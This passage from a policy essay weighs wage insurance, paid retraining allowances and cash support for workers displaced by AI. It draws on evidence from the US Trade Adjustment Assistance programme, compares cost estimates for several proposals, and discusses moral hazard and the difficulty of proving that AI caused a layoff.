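where w₀ is the old wage and w is a lower new one. Someone who used to earn $50,000 and takes a $40,000 job gets $5,000 a year on top. If the only offer is $30,000, the top-up is $10,000 a year until the worker reaches the limit, so accepting the worse job costs $5,000 of income instead of $10,000.

The payments make any job offer worth more, so people look harder for work. They also lose more by turning down a poor offer, so they accept lower wages than they otherwise would. The two years of payments begin when the worker starts a new job or when UI runs out, whichever comes first, which adds pressure to find work quickly. A worker with 26 weeks of UI who takes a year to find the $40,000 job loses six months of payments, or $2,500.

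For the same reasons, wage insurance makes full-time study less attractive. If the invented worker could claim it at any age, it would pay $5,250 a year toward the gap between the old wage of $52,500 and the new wage of $42,000, reaching the $10,000 limit just before the two years were up. If the worker had to choose between wage insurance and training, as people did in the pilot, a year of study would cost $40,200 instead of $30,200. The raise needed to break even over 20 years would rise from $2,220 a year to about $2,960, or 7% of the new wage, the same percentage that displaced students gained in Ohio.

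A rule that let people claim wage insurance after a course would reduce this penalty but not remove it. A graduate who earned more because of the course would still lose 50 cents of insurance for every extra dollar until the payments ended.

The penalty matters less for older workers. Someone with eight working years left would need a raise of almost 11% to recover the $30,200, so steering them towards a job does little harm.

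### What happened to workers just over 50

The age limit created a natural experiment, in which Hyman and colleagues compared people who had just turned 50 when they lost their jobs with people slightly younger. They used payroll records from 24 states and Washington, D.C., to follow 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms that had applied for TAA.

The rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the three economists looked at similar layoffs for which the Labor Department had refused TAA. Two years after those layoffs, workers just over 50 were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a job than workers just under 50. In the approved groups, the over-50s were 8.8 points more likely to have one. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference, about 16 points.

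| Over the four years after the layoff | Just under 50, approved groups | Effect of being eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first new job | 5.9 quarters | 1 quarter shorter |
| Total time out of work | 7.2 quarters | 1.3 quarters shorter |
| Total earnings, without the subsidy | $68,630 | $18,260 higher |
| Found a new job at some point | 80% | No clear change |
| Pay in first full quarter back at work | $7,929 | No clear change |
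| Moved to a different industry | 69% | No clear change |

The effect on employment was 8 to 17 points during the first two years and had disappeared by the end of the fourth. About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from more time in work.

Starting pay did not fall, which is surprising because the scheme encourages people to accept lower wages. Pay probably held up because job offers get worse the longer people are out of work, so those who returned sooner avoided some of that decline. Supporters had hoped that the subsidy would also move people into growing industries, where they could learn a new trade on the job. The study found no sign of that among workers of this age, many of whom changed industry anyway.

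The economists estimate that wage insurance left the government about $7,700 better off per eligible worker. The government paid roughly $2,970 per eligible worker in wage insurance and $149 in administration, and recovered $10,818, a little over half of it through lower spending on unemployment insurance and the rest through tax on the extra earnings.

Such a large response to such a small payment calls for some caution. Only about 53% of eligible workers knew about the scheme. If only they responded, each gained about $34,000 over four years, half of what the slightly younger workers earned in total. The economists' own job-search model predicts that wage insurance would shorten time out of work by about half a calendar quarter, but they measured a full quarter.

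Even if the true savings were half as large, at $5,400, the government would still come out ahead. But it might save less on other workers. TAA paid some people benefits for more than two years, so a quick return to work saved a lot of money, whereas most claimants today run out of UI after 26 weeks or less. Even with no saving on benefits, the extra tax of about $5,000 would cover the cost. If the effect were also half as large, the scheme would cost the government around $600 per worker, which is still very cheap.

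Schemes elsewhere did less well, apparently because of their rules. A Canadian trial offered to cover 75% of the loss only for people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and it had modest effects. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few applied.

A national scheme for millions of workers could also have different effects. Fewer than 0.3% of new UI claimants were eligible for the TAA version, and employers did not know which workers were eligible. If every displaced worker had the subsidy, employers might offer less, knowing that the government would make up half the difference between the old wage and the new one. In a town with few vacancies, workers who searched harder would mostly take jobs that other local workers would otherwise have had.

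Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, tentatively concluded from Virginia records that wage insurance may help workers about as much as training in the long run. They used a simpler comparison of age groups, which understates the benefit of wage insurance, according to the later study, because earnings after a layoff fall with age and this hides the jump at 50. If the two policies are roughly equal, wage insurance is better value for this age group, since it requires no tuition or year out of work.

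### Who would qualify, and who would pay

Current proposals differ mainly over whether to repair UI for everyone or build something new for AI.

The Economic Policy Institute wants to reform unemployment insurance with higher benefits that last longer, wider and more uniform eligibility, better data, and changes to the incentives that can lead employers to resist claims. These reforms would mainly help workers with cash, and they would reach people who lose their jobs for any reason, whether or not they want to retrain.

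The Washington Center for Equitable Growth points out that policies relying on UI may miss many people who lose jobs, because benefit claims have not risen along with unemployment in 2026. The centre's more recent *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty about how fast AI will displace people does not justify delay.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions and similar worker organisations run their own unemployment funds alongside the state ones. Workers who lost a job could choose a fund, which would pay benefits, arrange retraining and match them with jobs. The government would have to certify each organisation. Payroll contributions from employers and workers would go to the worker's chosen fund, along with federal subsidies, and a fund could charge more for extra services.

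This would not by itself increase benefits, and Hertel-Fernandez wants broader UI reform alongside it. Its more direct effect would be on information and trust. Under TAA, take-up was higher in states where more workers remembered a visit or briefing about the programme, and a union that already knows the workforce could presumably do that outreach well. But many of the office workers most exposed to AI have never belonged to a union, and only about one in ten US workers does. A poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, found that at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides.

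Two ideas would be closer to insurance against the cost of changing jobs. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes and costs a way to protect workers from disruption by AI. Litan has written in favour of wage insurance since the 1980s, and he co-wrote an older plan, Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*. It would have covered half of the pay that displaced full-time workers lost by moving to a lower-paid job, up to $10,000 a year for two years. The estimated cost was about $3.5 billion a year in the mid-2000s. Prices have risen by well over half since then, so the same plan might cost about $6 billion a year now.

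The earlier training proposal by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan would encourage displaced workers to study while holding a full-time job. They estimated that covering the full cost of two years' study for 100,000 workers would have required $7.4 billion, compared with about $1.1 billion for covering only tuition, books, fees and transport. The saving depends on whether people with children can study while working full time, and many would probably choose a shorter course or give up.

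Senator Wyden's bill fits the lost-income argument most closely because it would pay people an income while they retrain. Before he introduced it, aides told The New York Times that it would add to ordinary unemployment benefits (*The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*). Wyden had earlier helped lead a failed attempt to expand unemployment insurance after the pandemic. The article also reports the idea that states could set up unemployment-style benefits for contractors, whom unemployment insurance mostly doesn't cover, along with health and retirement benefits that move with the worker.

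AI companies have offered their own plans. According to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, Anthropic's policy framework proposes training grants, wage insurance and looser occupational licensing for a milder rise in unemployment. It addresses what happens if work stops providing people with an income only in the tier with the most disruption. These companies sell the technology that may displace people, and a taxpayer-funded plan suits them better than a levy on AI would.

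Reviving TAA, as the stalled Senate and House bills would do, would not reach most of the workers these plans are meant to help. For example, an insurance clerk replaced by software would need a different law to get support.

### A budget for 100,000 trainees

We assume that each trainee is in the position of the invented worker, who used to earn $52,500 and would draw about $9,000 in UI and earn $25,200 if they did not study for a year. The allowance replaces UI, so the last column is net of the benefits the government would have paid anyway.

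| Allowance as a share of old wage | Trainee's income, compared with job-hunting | Allowances and tuition | Extra public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About $8,000 lower | $3.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 65% | About the same | $3.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 80% | About $7,800 higher | $4.7 billion | $3.8 billion |

These costs per head are plausible. Hyman and colleagues report that TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022. That is about $27,000 each, and many of those workers took no course. The budget leaves out health insurance, and administration might add $0.1 billion or more.

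No single allowance rate suits everyone. A worker who could start the $42,000 job tomorrow needs 80% of the old wage to match it. One who would be employed for only 30% of the year would get about $23,900 from wages and UI, so an allowance of 46% would be enough. At a uniform 65%, the first worker would lose $7,900 by studying and the second would gain $10,200, regardless of the course's quality. A uniform allowance would therefore attract mainly people with poor job prospects. That would keep the lock-in effect small, but these people might also have the most trouble finding work after the course.

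Costs rise faster than course length. At the 65% rate, a six-month course costs about $1.1 billion for 100,000 people and a two-year course about $6.9 billion. The second year costs more than the first because the government saves on UI only in the first year. The second year also leaves trainees worse off, since most would otherwise have had a job for all of it.

The next table takes the $3.0 billion programme and varies the deadweight.

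| Would have trained anyway | Where researchers found a similar share | Cost per extra trainee | Raise needed to repay society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | TAA participants | $50,000 | 7.5% |
| Two-thirds | Swedish workers on study support | $90,000 | 9% |
| 94% | Poor teenagers in Britain | $500,000 | 27% |

In the last column, the cost to society is each extra trainee's lost work and tuition, $30,200, plus the harm that the taxes do. The allowance itself is left out because it moves money from taxpayers to trainees. The table uses 25 cents of harm for every dollar raised, one of the assumptions in Hyman's study of TAA training, and spreads the gain over 20 years at 4% interest.

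The 7% gain in Ohio falls slightly short of the figure in the first row, while the 14% gain from the WorkAdvance programmes easily exceeds the figures in the first two. If deadweight were near the British level, almost no scheme would cover its costs, although the money would still help the households that received it. Deadweight among displaced adults is probably much closer to the levels in the first two rows, because so few of them study without help.

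The cost also depends on how many people finish. If only 64% did, as happened with federal vouchers at community colleges, and the rest left halfway through and lost their allowances, the programme's cost would fall to $2.4 billion, but the cost per person who finished would rise from about $30,000 to $37,500. If two-thirds of those who finished would also have done so without the programme, each additional person who finished would cost about $112,000. By comparison, a 7% raise for 20 years is worth about $40,000 today.

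A programme of this size would reach about one in 11 of the 1.1 million long-tenured workers displaced in an average year. If 37% of the 1.1 million enrolled, as in TAA, the cost would be about $12 billion.

Economic growth from AI might help pay for a large new programme for displaced workers. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that if AI added half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth, federal debt after 30 years would be 39 points of GDP lower than now forecast. However, 30 of those points come from assuming that public spending would not keep pace with the economy. Tax revenue would rise by only 0.14% of GDP. Such a programme would therefore use up part of the apparent gain, just as spending more on schools or roads would.

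The growth might not arrive before the layoffs, either. Dynan and colleagues also consider a future in which 6% fewer people work and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. A payroll tax, the usual way to fund unemployment insurance, would then raise less money just as more people needed help.

### Would the payments keep people out of work?

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that programmes of this kind have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. Phil Gramm is a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, meaning that people behave differently when someone else bears the cost.

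The average TAA participant was behind similar workers after four years, and many participants drew the income without taking a course. With an 80% allowance, the hypothetical worker would be better off taking a useless course than looking for a job. Keeping the rate near or below 65% and paying some of the allowance on completion would weaken the incentive to take a useless course, but it would also shut out people who need the full amount each month.

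The objection is much weaker against wage insurance, which pays nothing to people who are out of work. The comparable risk is that workers settle for easy, badly paid jobs because the government subsidizes their wages. Hyman and colleagues looked for this and found no drop in starting pay, no move to worse employers, and no cluster of people earning just under the $50,000 limit.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

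A programme for AI layoffs alone would need someone to decide which layoffs count. Judging by TAA, this would probably be hard. TAA's investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still had to use considerable discretion to decide whether foreign competition or new machinery had caused a layoff. Over TAA's life they approved 60.6% of petitions, and workers' chances depended partly on which investigator was assigned their case.

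Software would make it harder to determine why a worker was laid off. An insurer might adopt an AI claims system, lose a large client and move work abroad in the same year, and its managers may not know which of these led to a particular clerk's layoff. Companies would also adapt to the rules. They would have a reason to blame AI if that got their workers more help, but to blame something else if the money came from a levy on employers who replace people with AI.

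The Economic Policy Institute adds that a separate programme would depend on Congress to renew it. TAA's lapse shows that the risk is real. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for UI instead, which already exists in every state and responds automatically to any kind of shock.

Others still see a place for a targeted scheme. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes "AI Displacement Insurance", which would provide both income and retraining. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring a programme of automation adjustment assistance that could expand as harm to workers increases.

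The best argument for a narrow scheme is that it costs less. At the 65% rate and TAA's 37% enrolment, a year of training would cost about $1.7 billion for the roughly 155,000 workers a year whose employers attribute their layoffs to AI. Opening the scheme to all 2.5 million displaced workers would cost about $28 billion. Congress could instead limit it to people who had held their job for at least three years, which would cut the cost to the $12 billion above. Payroll records can show how long someone worked for an employer, and nobody would have to establish why the job was lost. Wage insurance needs even less screening, because people who find an equally well-paid job receive nothing.

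### Weak courses, and cash without a condition

Paying people to study makes little sense if the course does not improve their job prospects. Governments can refuse to fund courses with poor results, as the United States does with its new Pell grants for short courses, but results take years to collect and so reflect an earlier job market. A college may also improve its results by turning away weaker students.

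Hyman and colleagues compare policies by how much recipients gain per dollar of net government spending. UI policies usually score between 0.4 and 1. TAA training scores 2.7, though that number rests on Hyman's very large estimates of earnings gains. Wage insurance has no finite score because they estimate that it saves the government money overall. For workers over 50, an allowance for a year-long course is hard to justify over wage insurance unless the course has an unusually good record.

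Another option is to give displaced workers cash and let them decide how to use it. Drawing on Jacob Leibenluft's study of TAA, the Economic Security Project calls for help that is fast, large enough for the disruption, and respectful of workers' choices. If the cash came without a training requirement, workers wouldn't be pushed into bad courses to keep their payments, as some may have been under TAA. They could also spend the money on moving, or on rent while they look for a job.

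Its weakness as a retraining policy is that most of the money would go to people who don't retrain. Dividing the $3.0 billion among all 1.1 million long-tenured workers displaced in a typical year would give each about $2,700, less than six weeks of average UI. That could pay a course fee, which seems to be an obstacle for people who have already chosen a course, but it isn't enough to live on for a year. Giving each of them the roughly $25,000 that a 65% allowance adds to ordinary UI would cost about $28 billion and would not lower the price of study.
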